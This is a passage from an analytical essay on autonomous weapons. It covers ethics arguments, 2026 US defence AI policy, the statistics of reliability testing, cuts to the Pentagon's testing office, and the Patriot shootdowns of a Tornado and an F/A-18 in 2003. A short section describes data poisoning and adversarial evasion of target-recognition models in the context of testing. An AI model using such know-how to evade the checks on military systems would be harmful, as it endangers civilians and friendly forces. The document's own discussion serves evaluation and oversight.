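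The original principle is more persuasive where operators are in real danger. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, note that Ukrainian drone pilots work so close to the front that they are at near-constant risk of death. A drone that let them work further back would protect them in the way Strawser had in mind. The principle also appears to favour automatic mode for the warship under attack, since that mode protects the crew. But other things are not equal if automatic mode also endangers an airliner, so the captain still has to compare the two dangers.

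### Human judgement is also poor

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealized human soldier. Critics often use the example of children who point toy guns at a soldier while their frightened mother looks on, and they say a human would see that it is a game. Heller asks the reader to imagine that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, has just seen a friend die, is surrounded by fighting, and may well shoot.

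He supports this with decades of psychological research. In one set of experiments, Patriot operators had to decide whether to attack aircraft that appeared on their screens one at a time. The earlier misleading evidence about an aircraft appeared, the more likely the operators were to rely on it, even when accurate information followed. In another study, US military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

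Heller finds similar errors in real attacks. In Kabul in 2021, a US drone strike on a car killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The operators expected a suicide attack with a car of that make and model, and discounted signs that this was a different car. Heller cites a similar explanation for why the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

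This is good evidence against assuming that a person's approval makes an attack safe. It does not show how often crews are wrong compared with the automatic mode, and a program given the same misleading data could make the same mistake. Bias can also affect the decision to activate the automatic mode. A captain convinced that an attack is coming may switch to it too readily, and nobody will then review each shot before the system fires.

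Heller thinks it is "only a matter of time" until autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers do. A commander needs to know whether this forecast has come true for the weapon they are considering. Heller would replace the popular demand for "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which makes the quality of the evidence supporting a certificate more important.

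### Lessons that only use can teach

A force that waits for complete evidence before using autonomy at all may never get that evidence. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine and the United States cannot keep up by deliberating. The size of Russia's lead is unclear, because CSIS says both that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems and that nobody has yet fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself.

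The remark about caution concerns experiments in training and exercises, where the United States controls the surroundings. CSIS also wants analysts to study each mission afterwards to find where the systems fail as autonomy gradually expands. So the argument supports giving a captain many hours of practice with automatic mode before a war, but not trying an unfamiliar mode for the first time under a civil air route.

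### How far US policy has adopted this view

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told the armed forces to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The document does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The instruction applies to military AI in general, from office software to planning tools, so it does not call for fielding unreliable weapons.

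Other parts of the strategy could affect weapons more directly. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy never mentions Directive 3000.09, but much of that directive is department policy rather than statute. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy also ordered the "any lawful use" contract wording that led to the dispute with Anthropic.

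Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts AI instead of by reliability or performance. This slightly overstates the problem, because the strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact" and for feedback from operators within days. But it sets metrics for deployment speed and none for how often a system fails.

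The White House memorandum of June 2026, which ordered the revision of the directive, is more balanced. It calls for agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. But it also plans a test range for AI and requires rigorous testing, and all the AI it covers must be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That requirement would be hard to meet with a drone that keeps searching for targets after losing its link, so the memorandum does not fully endorse the argument from jamming.

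The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, saying that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt quickly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer and move decisions and money closer to front-line units. An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as its start date and 7 January as the deadline for naming a nominee to command it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this type needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

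The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. Many of these could remain under remote control, so the command will not necessarily increase the use of automatic modes. It could help future commanders by collecting records of how the systems fail and passing them on. If it mainly rewards units for fielding drones quickly, commanders may receive weapons before anyone has written down what the weapons cannot do.

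### Moving risk from soldiers to civilians

A force can protect its own soldiers in ways that endanger civilians. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO lost nobody while about 500 civilians died. The ethicist Martin Cook said the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. The sociologist Martin Shaw calls this pattern risk transfer. The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must accept some extra danger, within limits, to spare civilians.

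Olsthoorn replies that unmanned aircraft may reduce the danger to both crews and civilians, because they can fly lower and slower than crewed aircraft and send back detailed images. In that case, insisting on a crewed aircraft would endanger the crew and civilians just to prove the crew's courage.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, work out when such a change is fair. They start with 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and compare several policies:

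| Policy | Risk to each person afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for all | 20 |
| Concentrate the risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Free half the people from risk and halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

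Concentrating the risk saves more lives than halving it for everyone, but it is unfair to the million people whose danger becomes five times greater. Freeing half the people from risk is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons are acceptable if they work like this, freeing soldiers from danger and making civilians safer than they would be with an all-human force. They also require the danger to civilians to be as low as technically feasible. They admit it is hard to know whether such weapons will be safer for civilians.

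The result depends on what would happen without the weapon. Olsthoorn points out that states use drones in places where they would never send a crewed aircraft. There the right comparison may be with no attack at all, in which case the drone adds to the danger. In missile defence, if automatic mode protects the ship but makes the airliner even slightly less safe than semi-automatic mode would, a strict reading of the test would count against automatic mode, unless the captain can remove the extra danger by blocking off the air route.

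If war becomes safer for soldiers, governments may start more wars. Heller finds this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, and thinks critics understate it, because weapons that spare civilians would also make war easier to accept. He replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. That may be true, but it only shows that the problem is old. The objection also concerns the decision to go to war, which a ship's captain does not make.

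### A race can excuse any haste

In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the side in favour of racing argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and that an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. If falling behind is always the greater danger, no test result could justify a delay. Both sides of the debate accepted that faster development matters but disagreed about whether rapid acceleration would provide security or lead to escalation.

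Simpson and Müller doubt that an arms race is inevitable, because many states agreed to give up anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, so it is weak evidence of what they would do now. Riesen avoids the issue by basing his case on protecting soldiers and civilians, whatever rivals do.

Even if the race is real, it takes place over years. It can justify paying for more test ranges or shortening the wait for approval, but it gives a captain no reason to choose automatic mode tonight, since the fleet will not fall behind if one ship stays in semi-automatic mode until morning.

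### From missiles to people

The arguments from speed and numbers are easiest to accept when the target is an incoming missile. It has nobody on board, it cannot surrender, and a delay of seconds may kill the crew under attack. Heller also treats missile defence as a simple case. But a person standing by a road may be a civilian, and a commander can often wait for a better look.

Heller replies that in most combat the law does not require soldiers to work out what an enemy combatant intends, so a machine would not need to either. For cases where intentions do matter, he cites research showing that people often mistake fear for sadness and sadness for anger. He concedes that in a case like the children with toy guns, only a human may be able to judge the situation correctly.

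Simpson and Müller look for a middle ground in weapons targeting vehicles. They expected that within a decade autonomous weapons would be able to tell tanks and artillery from civilian vehicles by their heat and shape, and to recognise the pickup trucks with mounted machine guns that fighters used in Syria. The case is stronger for tanks than for pickups, since a pickup carrying pipes could look much like an armed one.

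Riesen argues that machines could be gentler than soldiers, because an army can accept losing a machine that holds its fire. He cites an engineer's hope for a "dream machine" that would destroy a person's weapon without harming the person. A frightened civilian who keeps a gun for protection would then lose the gun instead of being killed. Such a machine would answer much of the objection to attacking people, but it has not been built, and a commander today has to choose among existing weapons.

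## How much tests and past use can show about reliability

Heller's proposal to certify autonomous weapons depends on knowing how often a weapon goes wrong. The captain of the warship off the hostile coast has to estimate this rate from whatever evidence is on board. That may be a summary of official trials, the maker's figures, the crew's own exercises and a report from another ship that used the system in combat.

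### Where the figures come from

Makers of target-recognition software often quote its accuracy, meaning the share of a set of recorded images or radar tracks that it classified correctly. A useless program can have high accuracy. If a set contains 990 aircraft and 10 missiles, a program that calls everything an aircraft is 99% accurate but never identifies a missile. The captain therefore needs separate accuracy figures for missiles and aircraft.

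Accuracy also looks better than it should if the maker tests the software on the examples it learned from. To prevent this, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, has testers keep a separate set of data that shares no items with the maker's data and that the maker never sees. Even a score from separate data may be a poor guide to battle, because technical measures of a system may not track how well it performs in operations, as CNAS (2025) points out.

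Simulation can supply far more trials than a firing range. If each simulated raid takes two minutes, a hundred computers can run 300,000 raids in about four days. But this gives the failure rate of a simulated weapon in a simulated world. If the programmers left out the way low sun glitters on waves, none of the 300,000 raids will show how the weapon handles it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. It recommends running the weapon's actual software in the simulation where practical, and checking that simulated results match live ones in both average and spread.

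Live firings on a range can reveal faults in the radar, launcher or wiring that a simulation leaves out. They are expensive, so there are few of them, and the test area is kept clear of airliners. Operational tests use ordinary crews and try to reproduce a real mission and threat. An exercise can test the same crew that will be on watch, but the attackers are colleagues who follow safety rules, and the crew usually knows that a raid is coming. Only combat tests the system against a real enemy, but nobody controls the conditions or records everything that happens.

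### The rule of three

A weapon that has passed 300 trials without a failure may still have a failure rate above zero. One that fails on average once in 1,000 trials would pass 300 in a row about three times out of four.

To find out how high the rate could be, let *p* be the chance of failure in each trial, and assume that the trials are independent, so the result of one does not change the chances in another. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the luckier a clean record would be. Statisticians often draw the line at a 5% chance:

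(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a weapon's failure rate is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure. This means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, the chance of seeing no failures in those trials would have been at most about 5%. It does not mean that the weapon fails 1% of the time, or that there is a 95% chance that its failure rate is below 1%.

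| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 3 days |
| 300 | 1% | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 82 years |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. A weapon that failed once in 300 trials could have a failure rate of up to 1.6%.

The captain also has to count trials separately for each kind of error. Suppose 280 of the 300 trials used missiles and only 20 used aircraft that the system should have left alone. The bound on missed threats is then about 1%, but the bound on wrong engagements is about 14%, because a wrong engagement was possible in only 20 trials. Even a 1% bound on wrong engagements would not be very reassuring under a busy air route, where every aircraft is another chance of a mistake.

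### Conditions missing from the trials

The calculation assumes that the weapon will meet the same conditions in use as in its trials. Suppose that all 300 clean trials took place over a calm sea, and that 20% of tonight's tracks will appear among radar echoes from high waves. The trials place no limit on the failure rate for those tracks, which could in principle be 100%. The upper bound for the whole night is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%. Nobody expects the system to fail on every track among the echoes, but any reason to expect better has to come from knowledge of how the radar works.

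Gaps of this kind are unavoidable. The Department of Defense estimates in its guidebook that weather, terrain, clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. Repeating a test in the same conditions lowers the calculated bound but doesn't test the system in any of the others.

Engineers can often use equations to predict how a missile will fly in a stronger wind, but they may have no comparable way to predict how software that learned from examples will perform in new conditions. ARI describes how a recognition model trained on overhead images of Houston would do worse on images of Germany or Russia because the landscapes look different. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, reports that AI systems can struggle with tasks only slightly different from those they were designed for.

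Commanders sometimes create new conditions themselves by using a weapon in ways it wasn't designed for. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for buildings and other static targets. When aircrews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out new techniques for using the bomb, and they could watch the results and adjust. With an autonomous weapon, the software would have to do much of the adjusting, so testers would have to find out whether it could. The guidebook also recognises that commanders may mistakenly refuse to use a weapon in a new situation that it would have handled well.

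### Fewer trials than there seem to be

Suppose the testers ran their 300 trials over ten days, 30 a day, and that failures depend on something that stays the same all day, such as a layer of warm air that bends the radar beam. The trials then count as only ten independent tests, and the upper bound is about 26%.

Most cases fall somewhere between 10 and 300 independent trials. A common approximation is

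effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of trials in each batch. The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for how closely results in the same batch go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With 30 trials in a batch and ρ = 0.1, the 300 trials are worth about 77, and the bound rises from 1% to nearly 4%.

Testers can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because it contains no failures that could cluster on particular days. They have to judge it from how the weapon works. Because failures can cluster by day, 300 trials are better evidence when spread evenly over 30 days than over ten. Similarly, flying ten identical drones past the same lorry adds little to flying one, because they all run the same software.

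### Software updates

After the 300 clean trials, the maker issues an update, and the new version passes 30 trials. If the old trials still count in full, the upper bound is 3/330, or 0.9%. If they don't count at all, it is about 10%. One compromise is to count each old trial as half a trial. The 300 old trials then count as 150, and the bound is 3/180, or 1.7%.

How much weight earlier test results deserve after a software change depends on what the maker changed. If engineers altered only the layout of a display, most of the earlier results on how the software classifies tracks should still apply. They should still repeat many of the old tests, because even an improvement can conflict with older code, as it did in the Patriot at Dhahran. A retrained neural network is harder to judge. According to the Department of Defense manual, training on the same data more than once can produce different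 models, so a network trained on new data may differ from the old one in unintended ways. Engineers may also compress a model to fit the computer inside a weapon, and under the manual, testers consider how this affects the model's performance. A captain who receives an excellent test report should therefore check that it covers the version on board.

As Trumbull warned, a test report can go out of date if a weapon continues to learn in service. Such systems are not yet widespread, but the Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which may then affect how it crosses other brown ground. A system can also lose what it learned in training about rare events, such as a missile attack in the case of a warship's air defences, because it spends nearly all its time on common ones.

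Testers can plot failures over time as engineers fix faults, and extend the curve to predict when the weapon will be reliable enough. The guidebook cautions that most such models don't account for changes in the environment. Steady improvement on a desert range might therefore be little help in predicting how the weapon will perform at sea.

### An enemy who studies the weapon

The rule of three assumes that failures happen at random, but an enemy who finds a way to fool the weapon will use it as often as possible. ARI describes how researchers put tape on a stop sign in a particular pattern that made an image-recognition system confidently identify it as a speed limit sign. A million photographs of ordinary stop signs might not include that pattern, so a system could pass a million trials and then fail on every sign taped that way.

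An enemy can also interfere before the weapon exists, by slipping altered examples into its training data. This is called data poisoning. The software might learn to classify a certain type of civilian vehicle as military and still pass every test that did not include that vehicle.

The manual requires tests of poisoning and of evasion, which means manipulating the system's inputs so that it gets the wrong answer. The captain needs to interpret these tests differently from ordinary trials. If a skilled team tries for a month to deceive the system and fails, the system is probably hard to deceive for people with that much skill, time and knowledge of the weapon. Nobody can turn that result into a failure rate, and an enemy who has captured a working example may do better.

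### What combat records leave out

A long record without accidents can be weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose a system has spent 500 nights in automatic mode without firing at an airliner, but an aircraft that might look like a missile came within range on only 12 of those nights. The system has then had about 12 real trials, and the upper bound on its chance of wrongly engaging each such aircraft is about 22%.

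People also fail to notice errors. Suppose drones have made 1,000 attacks on vehicles and nobody has reported a wrong one. If investigators reach so few wrecks that they would discover only one wrong attack in five, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% for the rate of discovered errors, but 1.5% for the rate of all errors. In general, the bound for all errors is 3/(*n* × *d*), where *n* is the number of attacks and *d* is the share of errors that people discover. Estimating *d* can be hard without separately investigating a sample of the attacks.

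Successes can be hard to count too, as the Army's unsupported figure for the Patriot's successes in the Gulf War showed. If crews have used a system only where they expected it to work, a good record is evidence only about those places. Reliability also depends partly on the user, as Wood argues, so a record set by experts may be too optimistic for a new crew.

### Prior knowledge

Engineers could almost never show from live trials alone that a weapon fails less than once in 100,000 uses, but they usually have other evidence. For example, a munition that can only home in on radio signals will not home in on a lorry that emits none, so nobody has to test it against thousands of such lorries. Tests of separate components and the record of an earlier weapon with the same seeker can also help.

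Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with new trials. Suppose that before the trials, an engineer puts the probability that the failure rate exceeds some value *x* at (1 − *x*)ᵇ, where a larger *b* means more confidence that the rate is low. After *n* clean trials, Bayes' theorem changes that probability to (1 − *x*)ᵇ⁺ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05, as before, gives a bound of about 3/(*b* + *n*), so the prior knowledge is equivalent to *b* clean trials. If the earlier weapon's record is equivalent to 2,700 clean trials, then 300 new ones are enough for a bound of 0.1%, which would otherwise take 3,000. The engineer can also say that there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound, which the original rule does not justify.

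But all of this depends on whether the earlier record is relevant. Suppose the captain is 90% sure that the new seeker is as good as the old one, which for simplicity never fails. The captain thinks there is a 10% chance of a flaw that makes it fail in one trial out of 20. A flawed seeker would pass 30 trials in a row with a probability of 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. After 30 clean trials, the chance of a flaw is

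(0.1 × 0.21) / (0.1 × 0.21 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2.3%

The thirty trials are useful because the captain allowed for the flaw beforehand. An officer who had completely ruled it out would learn nothing from the clean trials and would have to blame the first failure on something else. The trials would also be useless if the flaw appeared only in rain and all 30 took place in dry weather. A flawed seeker would then pass as easily as a good one, and the chance of a flaw would still be 10%.

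### When a system displays its confidence

Some recognition software displays a confidence with each result, such as "missile, 95%". The crew has no reason to believe the number unless testers have checked such scores against what the objects turned out to be. Testers do this by collecting the tracks that the software rated at about 95% and counting how many were missiles. If 190 out of 200 were, the score is well calibrated at that level. If only 140 were, the crew should treat a displayed 95% as 70%.

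The result also depends on the mix of objects in the trials. Suppose half of them were missiles and the software's 95% was well calibrated. The odds were then 95 to 5, so a missile was 19 times as likely as an aircraft to produce those sensor readings. If only one track in 1,000 off the hostile coast is a missile, the odds become 19 to 999, and a displayed 95% means about a 2% chance that the track is a missile. Engineers can adjust the score for a different base rate, but they first need a good estimate of how common missiles are, and that can change as soon as a raid begins.

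The software's highest confidence ratings take the most testing to verify. To show that tracks rated at 99.9% are wrong no more than once in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 such tracks without an error. Software that is too confident in clutter and not confident enough in clear air may also look well calibrated on average. The image networks that confidently identified static as animals would have failed a calibration check only if the testers had thought to include static.

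### Public figures on performance

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the rate at which drones in Ukraine successfully engaged their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, a widely quoted figure. The lower rate is for drones that a pilot steers by radio, often under jamming. An operator normally still selects the target, so the figure mainly describes semi-autonomous weapons. It also doesn't show how many of the unsuccessful drones crashed in a field and how many hit something nobody meant to attack.

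Older figures show how much conditions can matter. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while the Maven software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Its developers have had nearly three years to improve it, so these figures are weak evidence about the present version. Maven also only recommends targets. Neither source gives the rate at which a weapon that selects its own targets attacks the wrong ones, which is what the captain most needs to know.

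### Changes at the Pentagon's testing office

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to independently assess whether weapons work. By January 2025 the office was reporting a lack of suitable facilities, tools and expertise for testing weapons against AI and other new technologies, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025). On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30.

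Sources differ on how many staff the office had before the cut. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives an earlier total of 126 positions. On any of these counts, the office lost more than half of its civilian posts and has recovered only some of them.

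The office oversaw 265 weapon programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Not all of the drop was due to the staff cuts, since some programmes had finished testing, merged with others or ended. But in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes in a fast-track process for new weapons. Its staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

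Defense News reports that the staff pointed to gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare. These gaps are serious for autonomous weapons because jamming is one of the conditions most likely to differ between a trial and a battle. The auditors found a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but no confirmed case of it. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety because the cuts are recent and fewer people are now looking for such faults.

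In his order, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025 he explained the broader policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That may be a good trade for a radio, which troops can try out and send back. But a fault that testers miss in an autonomous weapon becomes an operational risk for the commander who activates the weapon.

The public can also see less of the office's work. DOT&E (2026) sent its latest annual report to Congress on 13 March. By 31 July, all of its annual reports were gone from its public website, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The reason given was a fear that adversaries could use AI to exploit the data, and readers now need a special card, according to *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування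 зброї* by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал (2026). The watchdog POGO (2026) has archived copies. An officer with the right card should still be able to read new reports, but will get less help from outside experts who might have spotted a weakness in them.

Written guidance has become more detailed. The guidebook, published in September 2025, recommends certifying autonomous systems for one task at a time, much as armed forces qualify human operators, and withholding certification for tasks where the evidence is too weak. The operational testing manual requires plans for monitoring fielded systems and deciding when to retest them. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them are not mature.

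Better guidance helps only if people follow it. After comparing the Pentagon's testing policies with practices such as involving testers early and getting repeated feedback from users, GAO made 13 recommendations on those policies in December 2025 (summarized in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). Warren and Norcross wrote in August that the department had not addressed any of them.

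### Questions to settle before activation

The captain can't investigate all this in the 90 seconds before a missile arrives, so the staff needs to ask most of the questions before the ship sails and update the answers as conditions change. If nobody has an answer, the captain may be able to tighten a setting, for example by blocking off an air route if the system has never operated under one.

- Which version of the software is on board, and how many trials has that version had?
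- How many of those trials could have revealed a wrong engagement, how many could have revealed a missed threat, and how many failures of each kind occurred?
- On how many separate days and in how many places did the trials happen?
- Which of tonight's conditions, including air traffic, weather and jamming, were missing from them?
- Who has tried to deceive the system, and how much time and knowledge of it did they have?
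- If it has a good combat record, how would anyone have discovered its mistakes?
- If the case for it relies on an earlier weapon or on simulation, who has checked that the comparison is sound?
- If it displays a confidence, has anyone compared the scores with outcomes in conditions like tonight's?
- Has the crew on watch used it in those conditions, or did the good results come from a more experienced crew?

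## Whether experience and training teach the right degree of trust

When a captain asks which crew will be on watch, part of the question is how much that crew trusts the system. Ideally the crew's trust is calibrated, meaning that they rely on the system as much as its performance in the case at hand warrants. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than is warranted, and algorithm aversion is rejecting output when reliance is warranted. In an unusually well-documented case, the US Army came to trust an automatic mode of its Patriot missile system too much, although some of its own specialists had warned against doing so.

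### A mode built for a different war

One of those specialists was John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, who started working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that the semi-automatic mode gave crews only slightly more help than the Army's previous system, the Hawk, while the automatic mode was a much bigger step. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a missile shield that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

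Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because they expected it to fire only in a nuclear war. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where far more objects can be mistaken for a missile. Its automatic mode also gave the crew few chances to influence an engagement under way. Hawley's early studies helped to show that the mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, because it handled unusual or ambiguous tracks unreliably. Some people in the Army wanted to make it the normal way of operating, but when the first units received the Patriot in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode. The Army kept the mode because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

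### Confidence after 1991

From 1988 the Army upgraded the Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to manage each step. Crews therefore switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley heard several reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the system did not shoot any down. The Army was very pleased with the Patriot after the war, and Hawley thinks its self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

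The Gulf War was weak evidence for that trust. Eight years later, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) was still reviewing the dispute over how well Patriot had performed against Scuds. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have shown only that the system could hit missiles, not how often it would mistake an aircraft for one. The near misses were the best evidence on that question, but nobody seems to have treated them as a warning.

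In a 1992 paper on what automation research implied for air defence, Hawley argued for caution with the automatic mode. He says he "got nowhere". The Army then put less experienced soldiers in its crews and gave them less training. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that this information never reached training or procedures. Testers assumed that crews would compensate for the errors but did not check whether they could. Army investigators later criticised the training for "rote drills", in which crews practised fixed routines instead of working out what an odd track might be.

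By 2003 the crews were good at the drills, had heard about 1991, and had learned from their units' culture to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Hardly any of this experience could have shown them when the system was likely to be wrong.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit the second of two British Tornado jets returning to their base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how it happened.

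1. Ground crew checked the jet's transponder before take-off and found it working. It later developed a fault, probably in its power supply. Some faults of this kind did not trigger a warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know that they should follow the procedure for a broken transponder.
2. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
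3. The battery could query transponders in an encrypted mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.
4. The pilot began his descent towards the base. The Patriot's software classified tracks as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by using broad criteria based on many models from around the world. The descending jet fitted them.
5. A symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the track, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

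The crew followed their rules of engagement, and US Central Command concluded the same, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board of inquiry still listed the crew's training among the causes, because the training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's actual threats or on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

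The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds, though the two may be counting from different moments. The difference affects what better training could have achieved. With a minute, the crew could have radioed the neighbouring battery to ask about the track, but with ten seconds they could only have used what they already knew. If they had known how broad the criteria were, they might have realised that any aircraft descending towards them without a working transponder could look like a missile.

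### The F-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted to check again before the system fired. Units left the Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley describes what this led to on 2 April.

Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre all took it for a real Iraqi missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and locked on to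 a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed on his way back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*).

In other accounts, a person had a larger part in the decision. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which the Patriot recommended firing and an operator approved "without independent scrutiny" of the information available. If that study is right, the operator knowingly decided to fire, whereas in Hawley's account nobody did. But the approval added no protection, because the operator only repeated the machine's judgement. In both accounts, the people involved believed the track was a missile.

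According to Hawley, the commanders learned from the Tornado to trust the automatic mode less, and they added a safeguard. But the safeguard changed the meaning of a routine order, and the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Crews therefore need to practise with a new safeguard before relying on it, because it can lead to new mistakes.

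### What the numbers could teach a crew

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the main fighting, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were wrong. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying error rate runs from about 2% to 52%.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missile attacks with the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew in 30 days, or more than 4,000 for each missile. No Iraqi aircraft flew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

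Two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so an instructor could truthfully have told crews that the system almost never shot one down. Yet nearly one engagement in five was wrong, because real missiles were so rare. A crew deciding whether to fire needs the second figure, and can badly overestimate the system if it hears only the first.

The total also combines different types of track. Of the ten tracks that US units engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were real. The only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests why crews should trust the system more for some types of track than for others.

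A month of war would not have taught most crews to be careful either. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units in the field, and at most a few of them took part in a wrong engagement. As far as the rest could tell, the system had made no serious mistake in 30 days. A crew can't learn the rate of a rare failure from its own experience, so someone has to collect reports of failures from every unit and share them with all the crews.

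Armed forces also have to act on what they learn. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted transponder system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Its members were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

### Blame, restrictions and retraining

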